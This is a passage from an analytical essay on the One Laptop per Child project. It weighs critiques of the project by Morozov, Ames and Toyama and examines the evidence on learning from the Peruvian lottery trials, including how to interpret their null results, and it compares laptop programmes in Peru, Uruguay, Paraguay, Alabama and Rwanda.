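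The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel calls software that adapts to each child's level promising, provided that schools already have the computers. But most of the evidence for it comes from sessions outside school hours, when the computer did not replace a lesson. The evidence also concerns software that teaches particular skills, which differs from the free exploration Papert had in mind.

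### Whether it was ever a plan for poor countries

The obvious objection is that poor countries lack the support the laptop is supposed to need. Kraemer and colleagues acknowledge this, and they cite evaluators who consider a nationwide programme beyond the resources of any developing country. A plan that requires trained teachers, repair shops and reliable power can work only in countries that are already fairly well off. Warschauer and Ames come close to this conclusion. They think laptops may help pupils in middle- and high-income countries that pay for proper support, but that the poorest countries should spend the money on something else.

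OLPC had offered the laptop as help for children without a competent teacher. In Munich in 2007, Negroponte said that the project was about "leveraging the children themselves", not about training teachers, building schools or writing a curriculum. He left out support deliberately, because he thought that children could largely do without it. If he was wrong, the main reason for choosing laptops fails, so the objection concerns the project's rationale as well as its cost.

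Walter Bender, who had been OLPC's president of software and content, gave the best reply. He had left in 2008 after disagreements with Negroponte and began working with the project again in 2010, once the OLPC Association assured him that it would take support in the field seriously. Warschauer and Ames quote him as saying that "building a learning environment is hard work" and that a programme has to deal with logistics, training, teaching methods and the community as well as computers. On this view, a programme can help to build institutions, so a country need not have them all beforehand. Small projects in Nepal, Nicaragua and Afghanistan were already trying to do this.

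Bender is right that poor countries with weak institutions can still provide some kinds of support. Kenya ran a structured teaching programme nationally, and such programmes work even when teachers have had little training. But his version of OLPC is a different project from the one Negroponte offered governments at $20 per child per year. It costs several times as much and depends on the slow work with teachers that the laptop was supposed to bypass. A ministry able to organise lesson plans and coaching in every school would already have most of what Kenya bought for $8 a pupil, and would still need a reason to spend another $45 a year on a laptop.

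## The case that the project answered the wrong question

Critics who call OLPC solutionist doubt that schools needed the laptops in the first place, whereas Walter Bender wanted the project to support them properly. Three writers have made the critics' case at length, and each blames something different. Evgeny Morozov blames the way technologists define problems. Morgan Ames blames the laptop's strong appeal to the people who made and promoted it, which she traces to their memories of childhood. Kentaro Toyama, who worked at Microsoft Research India studying how the world's poor use technology, thinks enthusiasts misunderstand what any device can do.

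A reader can accept one of these arguments without the others. If Toyama is right, for example, a laptop designed to solve a carefully studied problem, and designed without nostalgia, would still help the strongest pupils most.

### Defining the problem by the tool

In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov argues that many social problems do not suit a quick technical fix. He also argues that technologists often try to fix things that are not problems, such as ambiguity in politics, which he thinks is often a virtue. Only the first complaint applies to OLPC, because children leaving school unable to read is a real problem.

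Schools can fail their pupils for many reasons, including hunger, absent or overworked teachers, and lessons in a language that nobody speaks at home. A project that began with these problems would have to find out which mattered most in a given country before choosing a remedy. OLPC began with a computer for children, which Papert had been promoting for decades, and with his account of what was wrong with schools. *Charismatic Technology* (Ames, 2015) quotes him calling the classroom "an artificial and inefficient learning environment" in a book from 1980. Neither the computer nor Papert's diagnosis came from a study of schools in Peru or Nigeria.

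OLPC also offered the same laptop as the answer to different problems. *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide* (Ames, 2021) cites a 2007 video in which Negroponte said he knew of no better way than OLPC to tackle poverty, war and environmental problems. People who had studied those problems separately would be very unlikely to all arrive at the same laptop.

People can reasonably start with a new tool and look for problems it might solve, as long as they are prepared to find that it solves none. Morozov seems to accept this. In *Book review*, Powell (2013) reports his view that technology can improve things if people ask why and how they are using it, although she finds that he does not develop the critique very far.

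Other readers use the word much more broadly. ITIF's *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013), a hostile review from an American technology think tank, describes solutionism as the belief that the world needs fixing. World Wide Words' *Solutionism* describes it as the belief that technology can solve all our problems. The first definition would include every doctor, while the second would include hardly anyone. Unlike either of these, the narrower meaning, defining a problem by the tool at hand, distinguishes some projects from others.

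Morozov's charge of solutionism would fail against OLPC if an open-minded study of schools in poor countries had ranked laptops among the top priorities. The evidence for structured pedagogy now makes that unlikely, but most of it did not exist in 2005. Still, India's education ministry compared laptops with teachers and school facilities at the time, and declined to join the project.

### The charismatic laptop

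Morozov's argument does not explain why so many capable people believed in the XO. Google, Red Hat and other companies gave OLPC millions of dollars and their programmers' time between 2005 and 2008. Ames explains this belief by describing the XO as a charismatic technology. She takes the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who used "charismatic authority" for the power of religious leaders whose followers credit them with extraordinary gifts. In her account, people can be devoted to an object in the same way. They value it for what it promises to do and stay devoted even when it fails to do it.

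Ames's clearest example is the hand crank. *Selling a Charismatic Technology* (McCray, 2020) describes the laptop's unveiling in Tunis in 2005, where Negroponte said that one minute of cranking would run it for 40 minutes. Kofi Annan tried the crank and it broke off. Ames found that all the XOs in use charged from ordinary mains adapters, yet journalists were still writing about the crank a decade later. Admirers also called the key that displayed a program's code revolutionary, but web browsers had long had a similar function, and Ames never saw anyone use the key in months of observation.

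Ames traces much of this appeal to what she calls nostalgic design. She told Henry Jenkins that she had read dozens, perhaps hundreds, of online discussions in which contributors compared the XO with the Commodores, Amigas and Apple IIs they had used when they were young. They also used this comparison to justify making the XO slow. Computers without fancy graphics had captivated them, so they saw no reason why a child in Paraguay would need such graphics. But the children wanted videos and the web, which the XO handled badly.

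The designers' memories were also unrepresentative, because most of their classmates had taken no interest in computers. Ames told Henry Jenkins that when she pointed this out to friends who had worked on OLPC, they often replied that the XO would have a more universal appeal than the earlier machines. They could have tested this claim on a few hundred children.

Ames also argues that OLPC designed the laptop for a "technically precocious boy". Guzdial, in *Developing Computational Solutions With Humility*, recommends her book but does not see how gender played a role. He points out that Cynthia Solomon helped create Logo and that Mary Lou Jepsen was OLPC's chief technology officer. These examples show that women built much of the technology, but its designers could still have had a boy in mind as the user, as Ames claims. The case against OLPC does not need both this claim and the claim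 about interest, which is easier to check.

Charisma is a theory about why people support a technology, and it doesn't address whether the technology works. Ames says she is not trying to prove charisma wrong. Her earlier examples of charismatic technologies include railways, electricity and the telephone, which changed people's lives enormously but did not bring the harmony that enthusiasts had predicted. So a critic cannot infer from the XO's charisma that it was a bad idea.

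The theory does better at explaining what happens to the money. According to Ames, reformers must promise dramatic results to win funding, then either admit that they fell short or pretend that they succeeded. Either way, the funders consider the project finished and leave. Paraguay Educa, the charity that ran the XO project in Paraguay, had a similar experience. Ames reports that donors gladly paid for an innovative laptop but would not pay for its upkeep or for continued training.

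The XO's charisma survived contrary evidence better with some people than with others. Negroponte's belief in the laptop hardly changed for years. Toyama, blogging as The Jester, recalled him comparing laptops to vaccines and suggesting that nothing that required experimental evaluation was worth doing. The comparison was a poor one, since researchers routinely test vaccines in large controlled trials. But corporate funding had largely ended by 2009 and most governments never placed an order, so many other people could resist the laptop's appeal or get over it.

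### What the children in Paraguay did

Ames's best evidence comes from in and around Caacupé, a provincial town where Paraguay Educa worked. Her dissertation, *From MIT to Paraguay* (Ames, 2013), describes six months of ethnographic fieldwork, much of it spent watching how people used the laptops in daily life. She did most of the fieldwork in 2010 and returned in 2013, which may be why her later book gives the total as seven months. The project had about 9,000 laptops by then and eventually about 10,000. She also spent shorter periods in other countries, including four full days of observation in Uruguay.

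*The Charisma Machine* (Ames, 2019) reports that about two-thirds of the pupils hardly used their laptops. This group consisted of the 15 percent of all pupils whose laptops were too badly broken to use, and about half of all pupils, who were not very interested or found the laptop too frustrating. The remaining third mainly played games, listened to music and watched videos. Some found ingenious ways around the XO's limits and passed files from child to child. They also deleted educational programs to make room, which OLPC's principle of child ownership entitled them to do.

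Lessons with the laptops went badly too. Some of the classrooms Ames visited had only one power socket. A teacher who planned a lesson around a particular program would find that some pupils had removed it, others had forgotten to charge their laptops, and some batteries ran out halfway through the class. Most teachers soon gave up on teaching with the laptops.

OLPC had supplied 1 percent extra laptops as spares, according to Ames's interview with Henry Jenkins. But a little over a year after the handout, 15 percent of the laptops did not work, and at least another 15 percent had faults such as missing keys or dead spots on the screen. By 2013, one participant estimated that, counting generously, 40 percent were usable at all.

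These findings seriously weaken the idea that children will take to a laptop and teach themselves. They are less decisive on whether OLPC answered the wrong question, because Ames groups bored pupils with frustrated ones. When a child ignores a working laptop, that is evidence that it met no need of hers, which can't be said if she gave up because the battery kept dying. Many children preferred to be with their friends and families, which suggests that boredom was common, but more of them might have used a better machine.

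Some Latin American scholars reject Ames's book altogether. In *Response to Morgan Ames' Letter*, Almeida, Baranauskas and colleagues (2021) accuse her of selecting her data and ignoring research from the region, including a 150-page Brazilian book on the XO in schools. They were defending an open letter whose signatories included Cecilia Rodriguez Alcala, whom Randles (2018) identifies as the founder of Paraguay Educa. The complaint is fair insofar as Ames generalizes from Paraguay to countries whose governments ran their programmes differently, but it does not disprove what she saw in Caacupé. Her evidence from that one project shows that children given laptops do not always teach themselves, though it cannot establish how often they do.

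### Technology as an amplifier

Toyama's argument would apply even if the laptops never broke. His essay *Can Technology End Poverty?* (Toyama, 2010) opens with him praising a ten-year-old boy for typing "Alaska" into a public computer in a village three hours from Mumbai. It was the lead essay in a *Boston Review* forum, and NewPages' *Can Technology End Poverty?* lists Negroponte and Morozov among those who replied. In a passage he reprinted on his blog (The Jester, 2010), Toyama sums up his research by calling technology "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity", not a substitute for either.

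As it stands, this is too easy to defend. When a technology works, one can always find some capacity that was there already, and when it fails, one can always find some that was missing. A version that could turn out to be false needs a measurement made in advance:

*If people differ in capacity before a technology arrives, and all of them receive the same technology, those with more capacity will gain more from it.*

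In the simplest case the gain is proportional to capacity:

*G = m × C*

Under the thesis, a person's gain from a technology equals their capacity, measured beforehand, multiplied by a positive number that depends on the technology. Suppose that number is 0.1 for a laptop, and two pupils score 40 and 60 on a test that measures their capacity. The laptop would raise their scores to 44 and 66, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 22. If the laptop instead added 5 points to each score, the gap would stay at 20 and the thesis would be wrong about that laptop.

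A series of randomized trials in which weaker pupils gained at least as much as stronger ones would refute Toyama. The tests would have to be hard enough to leave the stronger pupils room to improve, since otherwise the gap could shrink merely because those pupils had reached the top of the scale. Researchers would also have to define capacity in advance, whether as test scores, teaching quality or parents' education.

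Toyama made a stronger claim in a debate with Negroponte at MIT in December 2010. MIT News quotes him as saying that computers help students in schools that are already good but tend to hurt schools that function badly. Magnification alone does not imply this, because magnifying a little good teaching should produce a small gain, not a loss. He could reply that a computer also magnifies intent, including a bored pupil's intention to play games. That is plausible, but it gives him another way to explain any result unless he says beforehand whose intentions will matter.

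The tablet experiment in Ethiopia is an awkward case for Toyama. Most of the children learned letters and some English words without a teacher. If capacity means the teaching available in the village, technology did replace some of it. Toyama could point instead to the children's curiosity or to the outside specialists behind the project. But if capacity includes that of everyone who helped make a device work, no successful device could be evidence against his claim. Iodized salt looks like an even clearer counterexample, because it helps the worst-off people most. However, his evidence concerned information and communication technology, so salt is a counterexample only to the broadest reading of his claim.

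### Where amplification and complementary inputs disagree

Toyama's thesis closely resembles the idea of complementary inputs, and both imply that laptops will do more in a good school than in a bad one. They differ over what the bad school lacks. Someone who believes in complementary inputs thinks it lacks things a project can buy, such as repairs, training and lesson plans. Toyama thinks the shortage is in people's abilities and motivation, which a project cannot supply along with the laptops.

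A researcher could test the formula for complementary inputs against Toyama's thesis in a single well-supported class. Every pupil there has a working laptop, the same trained teacher and the same lessons, so *H* and *S* in the formula are both 1 and every pupil should gain *k* points. If Toyama is right, pupils who started with more skill or more help at home should still gain more. The researcher would need to record family background and test scores before the laptops were handed out, and test the same pupils again afterwards. Toyama would be right if the gap between these pupils and their classmates grew by more than it did in a similar class without laptops.

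Ames's fieldwork offers weak evidence for his view. She looked for children whom OLPC would have counted as successes and found a handful, who used the creative programs, ran photo blogs or learned some basic technical skills. All of them had an adult at home, usually a mother or an aunt, who encouraged them to do more than play. Many already had another computer at home, which was rare in Paraguay in 2010. Even these children were limited, because most of the internet was in English and their town offered few opportunities. She thinks the project enriched their lives but did not transform them.

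The hint is weak because Ames started from the successes and worked back to their families. To know whether encouragement made the difference, we would also need to know how many of the bored children had encouraging mothers. Someone who believes in complementary inputs could also count the mother as one of them. The disagreement would then be about whether a project can supply what she does, perhaps through workshops for parents. A ministry could test this by trying it in some schools and not in others.

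### The charge of hindsight

One easy way to dismiss the arguments in this section is to say that solutionism cannot explain why a project failed, because critics tend to apply the label only after the failure. On this view, if the XO had doubled reading scores, people would now praise Negroponte's impatience and his confident guess about what children needed as visionary leadership.

To answer this, critics have to name signs that were visible beforehand. Three reasonable ones are that nobody studied the need, nobody planned a pilot, and no specific institution had agreed to maintain the product. Critics can check OLPC against these using what was known in 2005.

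One Laptop per Child had done no study of need that compared laptops with other remedies. Papert and Negroponte had experience of poor schools from earlier projects in Senegal, Costa Rica and Cambodia, but those projects also began with computers. In October 2005, as Ames recounts, Negroponte told MIT Technology Review that technology was "the only means to educate children in the developing world". If he believed this, he had no reason to study the alternatives. A modest survey would have exposed at least one bad assumption. Negroponte told governments to pay for the laptops out of their textbook budgets, but Ames found only one school in Paraguay that consistently used textbooks, which a church in Texas had sponsored.

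By September 2005, OLPC was asking each ministry to order at least a million laptops, so a country could not start with a small trial. Negroponte's best-known attacks on pilot projects date from 2006, which is strictly too late for this test.

Maintenance is a less clear-cut case. OLPC expected ministries to look after the laptops, so on paper an institution was responsible. But the $20 per child per year that Negroponte quoted covered only the purchase, and OLPC offered the laptops without requiring ministries to have technicians or a repair budget.

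OLPC therefore showed two of the signs plainly and the last one in part. Some people also objected at the time. African delegates at the Tunis unveiling raised the laptops' environmental impact and the danger of extending rich countries' power over Africa. The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, quoted a letter to MIT Technology Review from a Mexican reader who had seen that children in internet cafés were not reading Project Gutenberg, the free online library. Ames observed something similar in Paraguay years later. A retrospective for APC, a network that campaigns for internet access, also describes its writer as a sceptic from the start, but that recollection is weaker evidence of foresight than the printed letter.

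The reply shows that critics could have made the charge in 2005, but not that the signs predict failure. People who already knew how OLPC had turned out are likely to choose signs that fit it. A fair test would score many projects before their results were known, including ones that later succeeded. Two of the signs, the lack of a pilot and the lack of a repair budget, also fit the rival explanation that the idea was good but badly carried out. Only the lack of a study of need suggests specifically that the project answered the wrong question.

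The signs do at least distinguish between projects that hand out similar machines. In May 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools, Jack Dorsey of Twitter gave $10 million to buy 25,000 laptops for pupils in Oakland, California. Half the district's children lacked the computer and internet connection they needed for remote lessons, so a shortage of laptops was part of the problem. The local campaign worked with the school district and talked of raising $4 million a year for maintenance and support. By October 2021 it had handed out 29,000 laptops but was still looking for long-term funding. Ames suggested then that finding this money might be the hardest part, which can be checked against Oakland's later budgets.

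## What the trials found about learning

The best evidence on whether the XO helped children learn comes from Peru's lottery among 956 rural public primary schools in the country's poorest districts. Most were so small that children of different grades shared a teacher. The lottery led to two trials. One team visited about 320 of the schools after 15 months. Another, with some of the same members, followed 531 of the others for ten years. It left out 105 one-teacher schools because the government had decided to give laptops to all of them. A further trial in Lima, the capital, gave children XOs to use at home.

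### The first fifteen months

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017) compared 318 schools. Those that had won the lottery had 1.18 computers per pupil, while the rest had 0.12. The study found no effect on mathematics or language scores. In the 2012 working-paper version, which covers 319 schools, the average of the two scores was 0.003 standard deviations higher in the laptop schools. The standard error was 0.055, so chance alone could easily explain the difference.

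Pupils did use the laptops. In the week before the survey, 82 percent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26 percent elsewhere. The researchers also copied each XO's log of its last four sessions. Almost half the pupils had started four or more sessions in the previous week, and the average session lasted about 40 minutes. Word processing, web browsing and other standard programs made up about 45 percent of the applications opened, games 18 percent and music 14 percent. Programming, which Papert cared about most, made up only 5 percent, though this figure understates how much constructionist work went on, because a child can also make things with a word processor or a sound recorder.

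Cristia and colleagues also looked beyond test scores, as OLPC had wanted. They found no effect on attendance, time spent on homework, reading habits or motivation, and pupils in the laptop schools rated their own academic ability slightly lower. The reading result is surprising, because each XO came with about 200 books and only a quarter of the comparison pupils had more than five books at home. On average, pupils had read three books on the laptop since receiving it. The researchers found no sign that pupils' love of learning had grown, although a motivation questionnaire is a crude measure of it.

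The most encouraging result concerned general cognitive skills. Pupils took three tests: Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which they complete visual patterns; a verbal fluency test, in which they list words beginning with a given letter; and a coding test, in which they match symbols to numbers. Pupils with laptops scored an average of 0.11 standard deviations higher across the three, which the researchers equated to about five months of normal progress. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Testers also allowed too much time for the fluency or coding test in 40 percent of schools, though equally often in both groups. By the time the article appeared in a journal in 2017, its abstract described the evidence as "inconclusive".

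A 2013 survey in the longer trial found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations on the same three kinds of test, but it covered fewer schools, so the gain was not statistically significant either. Two weak results in the same direction are better evidence than one, and a small gain in these skills remains possible. However, the gain on Raven's test alone fell to 0.05, and the Lima trial found no effect on that test.

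### Laptops at home

Only about 40 percent of pupils in the first rural trial had taken their laptop home in the week before the survey. Some schools forbade it, and some parents feared having to pay for a broken or stolen machine. A supporter of OLPC could therefore object that the trial did not test child ownership.

In a trial in Lima, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues gave about 1,000 XO laptops to randomly chosen primary school children for use at home (*One Laptop per Child at Home*, 2015). These children scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on a test of using the XO. Their schoolwork did not improve, and their teachers reported that they made less effort. Some of their computer time at home replaced time on computers elsewhere, which many children in remote villages could not have had.

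The Lima trial did not meet OLPC's condition of saturation, since only some children in each school received a laptop. Because the laptops were for home use, teachers also had no particular reason to plan lessons around them. But if children with their own computers teach themselves, as Negroponte claimed, some gains should have appeared even without such lessons. Cueto and colleagues cite another experiment in Lima, by Malamud and others, in which giving children laptops with an internet connection at home did not raise achievement in the short term either.

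### Ten years in 531 schools

Fifteen months may be too short to show an effect on learning, since teachers might need several years to learn how to use laptops in lessons, and some benefits might not appear until secondary school. Cueto and colleagues tested both possibilities in the longer trial, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in December 2025. It covered 296 schools that won the lottery and 235 that lost. Before the laptops arrived, the two groups had similar test scores and about two computers for every 100 pupils. Nearly nine in ten schools had electricity, but fewer than half had piped water.

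The researchers compared the national examination scores of each year's second-graders (about seven years old) to see whether schools improved with practice. In the working paper's results below, a positive effect means that the laptop schools did better.

| Year | XOs per pupil in comparison schools | Effect on mathematics (standard deviations) | Effect on reading (standard deviations) | Schools with scores |
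|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.01 | −0.053 | −0.071 | 360 |
| 2010 | 0.03 | −0.105 | −0.123 | 335 |
| 2011 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 330 |
| 2012 | 0.24 | 0.043 | −0.004 | 380 |
| 2013 | 0.25 | −0.079 | −0.050 | 335 |
| 2014 | 0.32 | −0.196 | −0.204 | 299 |
| 2015 | 0.31 | 0.079 | 0.029 | 254 |
| 2016 | 0.34 | −0.093 | −0.050 | 220 |

The effects move up and down without a trend, and none is significant at the 5 percent level. The average effect over all eight years was −0.044 in mathematics and −0.056 in reading. Pupils' scores give no sign that teachers were gradually learning to use the laptops well.

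### How to read a null result

A null result is one in which researchers find no significant effect. It can mean that a programme does almost nothing, or that the study was too small to notice what it does. To tell these apart, one needs the range of effects that fit the data:

*range = estimate ± (1.96 × standard error)*

For mathematics over all eight years, the estimated effect was −0.044 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.049, which gives a 95 percent confidence range of −0.14 to 0.05. If researchers ran the same kind of trial many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true effect. The researchers can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics. They put the limit for reading at 0.03, although their school-level figures give a limit closer to 0.04.

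The 2015 estimate for mathematics was 0.079 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.119, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.31. This is also a null result, but the interval includes gains that most ministries would welcome, since an improvement of 0.31 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Someone with only the 2015 data could truthfully report finding no effect, yet would know very little about whether laptops work.

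Combining the years removes most of that uncertainty. The combined mathematics results rule out gains above 0.05 standard deviations, whereas the first rural trial could rule out only gains above 0.11. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The structured reading programme in Ghana raised scores by ten times as much, though on a different test. An upper limit is more useful to a ministry than a report that no effect was found, because it excludes a large benefit that the researchers missed and can be compared with what else the money would buy.

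The same range extends down to −0.14, so the trial is much better at ruling out a useful benefit than at ruling out harm.

The limit of 0.05 also applies only to second-graders, who had had a laptop for at most two years when they took the examination. The evidence for older children is less precise. The working paper's estimate for eighth-grade mathematics is 0.026 with a standard error of 0.045, which rules out gains above about 0.11. Tests that the researchers gave to fifth- and sixth-graders in 2013 do not rule out a gain of up to 0.25 in mathematics. A slow benefit from years of tinkering would be most likely to appear in these older pupils, and the trial is weaker evidence against a modest gain for them than the headline figure implies.

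### Finishing school on time

The researchers also followed individual pupils through secondary school to university entry. In the abstract of the October 2024 working paper, Cueto and colleagues reported "negative and significant effects" on completing primary and secondary school on time, but in the published abstract they reported no significant effects on completion at either level.

The estimates hardly changed. In the working paper, pupils in laptop schools were 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time than pupils in the other schools, about 70 percent of whom did so. They were also 3.1 points less likely to finish secondary school on time. *Do Children Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025) still listed both among the main findings in February 2025. A later brief on the published article, *The Effects of the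 One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), puts the primary school drop at 2.1 points but adds that the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The researchers mainly changed how much weight they put on a borderline result. The range for the effect on finishing primary school on time ran from a fall of about 4.4 points to a fall of almost zero, so taken alone the estimate was only just significant. But it was one of 13 outcomes in the main results on pupils, and testing 13 unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level gives about an even chance of at least one false positive, even if the programme does nothing. The outcomes here overlap, so the true chance is somewhat different, but the problem is the same.

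Researchers correct for this with q-values. The working paper gives a q-value of 0.134 for both kinds of on-time completion, which means roughly that about 13 percent of results this strong should be expected to be false. The usual limits are 5 or 10 percent. The working paper advised caution for this reason, but its abstract stated the results more confidently than its analysis did. *One Laptop Per Child*, the researchers' April 2025 summary for the economics website VoxDev, instead combined the outcomes into one measure of academic performance and one of years of schooling, and reported no significant effect on either.

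The published wording is safer, but it is not very reassuring. The estimate is consistent with anything from no change to a fall of four points, which makes it a much weaker null result than the one for test scores. It does not support the hope that laptops would keep children on track, and a small harm is quite possible. Most pupils who fell behind seem to have finished primary school eventually, since about 96 percent of pupils in each group completed it.

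One negative finding remained in the published abstract. In the laptop schools, the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower than the 87 percent in the comparison schools. According to the VoxDev summary, this difference is barely significant at the 10 percent level after correction. In the working paper, most of the effect is in the third and fourth grades. Teachers decide who repeats a year, so the laptops may have changed how teachers judged their pupils more than what the pupils knew. The teachers in Lima who reported less effort may have noticed something similar, but neither trial can confirm this.

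### What happened in the classroom

In November 2013 the researchers surveyed teachers and pupils in 140 of the 531 schools to find out why scores had not risen. For the laptops to help, teachers had to learn how to use them and then bring them into lessons.

The government had planned a 40-hour course for teachers in the laptop schools. About 63 percent of these teachers said they had received some training on the XO, compared with 28 percent in the comparison schools. Cueto and colleagues found no significant improvement in the teachers' digital skills, and the published abstract states without qualification that these did not improve. That is fair for ordinary computers and the internet, where the data rule out all but small gains, but too strong for the XO itself. Only 168 teachers took part, and the estimated gain of 0.16 standard deviations is consistent with anything from a slight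 loss to a gain of nearly 0.5. The training might therefore have taught teachers a fair amount about the XO without the survey detecting it.

Teachers in the laptop schools reported using computers in class only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in other schools, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reading and writing lessons accounted for about 0.4 of the extra hours and mathematics for about a quarter of an hour, which was probably too little to improve arithmetic greatly.

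Pupils became better at using the XO, by 0.41 standard deviations. Their skill with ordinary computers rose by 0.17, which was only marginally significant, and their internet skills did not measurably change. The programme's clearest benefit was therefore skill at operating the XO itself. That skill has some value, since part of it may carry over to other machines, but it is far less than Negroponte had promised.

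Pupils in the comparison schools also had access to computers, as the 3.7 hours indicate. About 60 percent of those schools had a desktop computer in 2013, and more than 80 percent had at least one XO. The trial therefore can't show what would happen in a school that went from no computers to one for every child. It also can't show what better support would have achieved, because no group of schools received it.

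### Laptops in the comparison schools and missing scores

The government began sending XOs to comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 per pupil. This makes any effect of the programme look smaller than it was. Between 2009 and 2016 the laptop schools had on average about 0.87 more XOs per pupil than the comparison schools. If each extra laptop per pupil has the same effect, the limit of 0.05 for mathematics should rise to about 0.06, which makes little practical difference.

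The correction would be larger if a few shared laptops produced most of the benefit. Most comparison schools had some XOs by 2012, so in later years the trial largely compared one laptop per child with one for every three or four. Papert objected to sharing, but pupils who did not have to share did no better. In 2009 and 2010, when the comparison schools had almost no XOs, the estimated effects on scores were all negative. Cueto and colleagues report that their findings hold when they look only at the earlier years. The 15-month trial also found no gain. It was shorter but was little affected by laptops in comparison schools, so the two trials make up for each other's main weakness.

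Another difficulty is that the national examinations covered fewer schools over time. The examination was meant for schools with at least five second-graders, and many village schools were shrinking. The researchers had scores from 380 schools in 2012 but 220 in 2016. This would bias the results if laptops affected which schools took part, but participation was about equal in the two groups, and leaving out the last two or three years did not change the overall finding. The main results give larger schools more weight, so the smallest schools have little influence on them. When the researchers counted every school equally, the negative effect on reading became significant. The eighth-grade results also cover fewer than half of the pupils who had taken the second-grade examination, in similar proportions in both groups.

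### Which pupils gained or lost

Toyama's amplification thesis predicts that pupils who start with more will gain more from the same technology. Cueto and colleagues' separate results for children whose caregivers had not finished primary school allow a rough test of this.

Some of these results fit the thesis. On-time completion of primary school fell by 3.9 percentage points for children with less educated caregivers and by 1.4 points for the rest. In one group of fourth-graders, the laptops lowered reading scores by 0.52 standard deviations among children with less educated caregivers and by a non-significant 0.15 among the others. One possible reason, based on the survey, is that the laptops increased use for entertainment at school by 23 percentage points among poorer pupils and by 8 among better-off ones.

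By eighth grade, however, children with less educated caregivers seemed to benefit slightly more from the laptops than other children, though the difference was borderline. Poorer pupils also gained more skill with ordinary computers, 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.08 for better-off pupils. Few pupils in these villages had access to a computer at home, but the better-off ones were presumably more likely to have used one somewhere, and so had less to learn.

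The fall of 0.52 is alarming, but it comes from a single year group of about 1,400 pupils, and researchers who split the data in this many ways will find some large differences by chance. The trial neither confirms nor refutes the amplification thesis, but it counts against the stronger hope that the laptop would help the worst-off children catch up at school.

### Uruguay, Nepal and the internet

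Outside Peru, the evidence on learning comes from weaker designs. Cristia and colleagues cite two studies that measure how much scores changed in schools with XOs and subtract the change in schools without them. If scores rose by 6 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimated effect of the laptops is 2 points. This assumes that scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the laptops. A lottery makes that likely, but it is a matter of judgement when officials or charities choose the schools.

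In Uruguay, Ferrando and others found gains in mathematics and language in 27 schools, but in Nepal, Sharma found no effect on mathematics and a fall in language scores in a charity's pilot in 26 schools. Neither study is strong enough to overturn the findings of the Peruvian trials. The Uruguayan result suggests that laptops may do better in a richer country, but schools that were already improving would show the same gains.

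Maria Lucia Yanguas studied the laptops' later effects in Uruguay by comparing year groups with more or less exposure to them in childhood. As Cueto and colleagues summarize her findings, the programme had no effect on high school enrolment or graduation, or on enrolment in higher education. Among those who went to university, there was some evidence of a shift from science and technology towards the social sciences. However, anything else that changed between one year group and the next could produce the same differences. The Peruvian trial can't be used to check the result on university subjects, since only 6 percent of its pupils enrolled in university on time.

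The most favourable evidence is still the study by Lakdawala and others of internet connections in Peruvian schools. The researchers used an event study, which lines schools up by the year they were connected and tracks their scores before and after. The scores came from the same second-grade examinations as in the ten-year laptop trial. Even the low end of the estimated gain after five years, 0.06 standard deviations, is larger than any effect of the XO consistent with the laptop trial's results.

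An event study can show whether scores were already rising before the internet connection, but not whether something else changed at the same time, such as the arrival of a more energetic head teacher or money for the building. The lottery makes the laptop trial stronger on this point, so its null result deserves more confidence than the gain from the internet. Both findings could still be correct. Even by 2019, fewer than a fifth of the comparison schools in the laptop trial had internet access, and the laptop schools had barely more, so most of the XOs lacked the connection that OLPC had considered essential. Cueto and colleagues suggest that the internet may offer benefits that a laptop alone does not, although they also mention differences between the schools and between the methods.

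The laptop schools had as much time to find a use for their machines as the connected schools had for the internet, but their scores relative to the comparison schools were no better in 2014, 2015 and 2016 than in the first years. If the internet did help, time to adapt cannot fully explain the difference in results. A lottery for internet connections among schools that already have laptops would show whether the lack of a connection limited the XO's effect on scores.

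## Whether the plan or its execution was at fault

Supporters of a laptop for every child can respond to the Peruvian trials by arguing that Peru ran its programme badly. The trials tested laptops in remote schools with little internet access and little help for teachers. Execution varied elsewhere. Uruguay, for example, repaired many laptops free of charge, while Birmingham, Alabama, repaired none. If poor execution was the problem, children in the better-run programmes should have benefited more from the same laptop.

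### Five programmes compared

In a 2010 article, Warschauer and Ames compared several programmes using official surveys, outside evaluations and their own fieldwork. Most of the table comes from that article.

| Place | Local conditions | Who maintained the programme, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Remote schools, some with one power outlet and most without internet | Education ministry; 10.5% of teachers got technical support and 7% got help with teaching | Use seems to have dropped after the first months; the government turned towards shared laptops |
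| Uruguay | Fairly rich country with a well-organized ministry | National government; internet in schools, free or subsidized repairs, light teacher training | Every primary pupil got a laptop, but over a quarter of the laptops were out of use in 2010 |
| Paraguay | Ten schools in and around a provincial town | A charity, Paraguay Educa; 15 full-time trainers and weekly technical visits | Classroom use rose, but most children mainly played, and the charity could not expand alone |
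| Birmingham, Alabama | Poor city in a rich country; most classrooms without internet | City government bought the laptops; two hours of paid training and no repairs | Most laptops in one school had stopped working within 19 months; the city ended the funding |
| Rwanda | 7% of homes with electricity; about $109 a year spent on each primary pupil | National government | Laptops for fewer than 5% of primary pupils by 2010; later, two computer labs per school |

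In Peru, some schools had only one electrical outlet, in the principal's office, so classes could hardly charge their laptops. Teachers in one-room schools often could not leave to attend training, and they did not want to travel to an unpaid course during their holidays. The government later planned centres where pupils would share twenty connected laptops, a projector and a screen.

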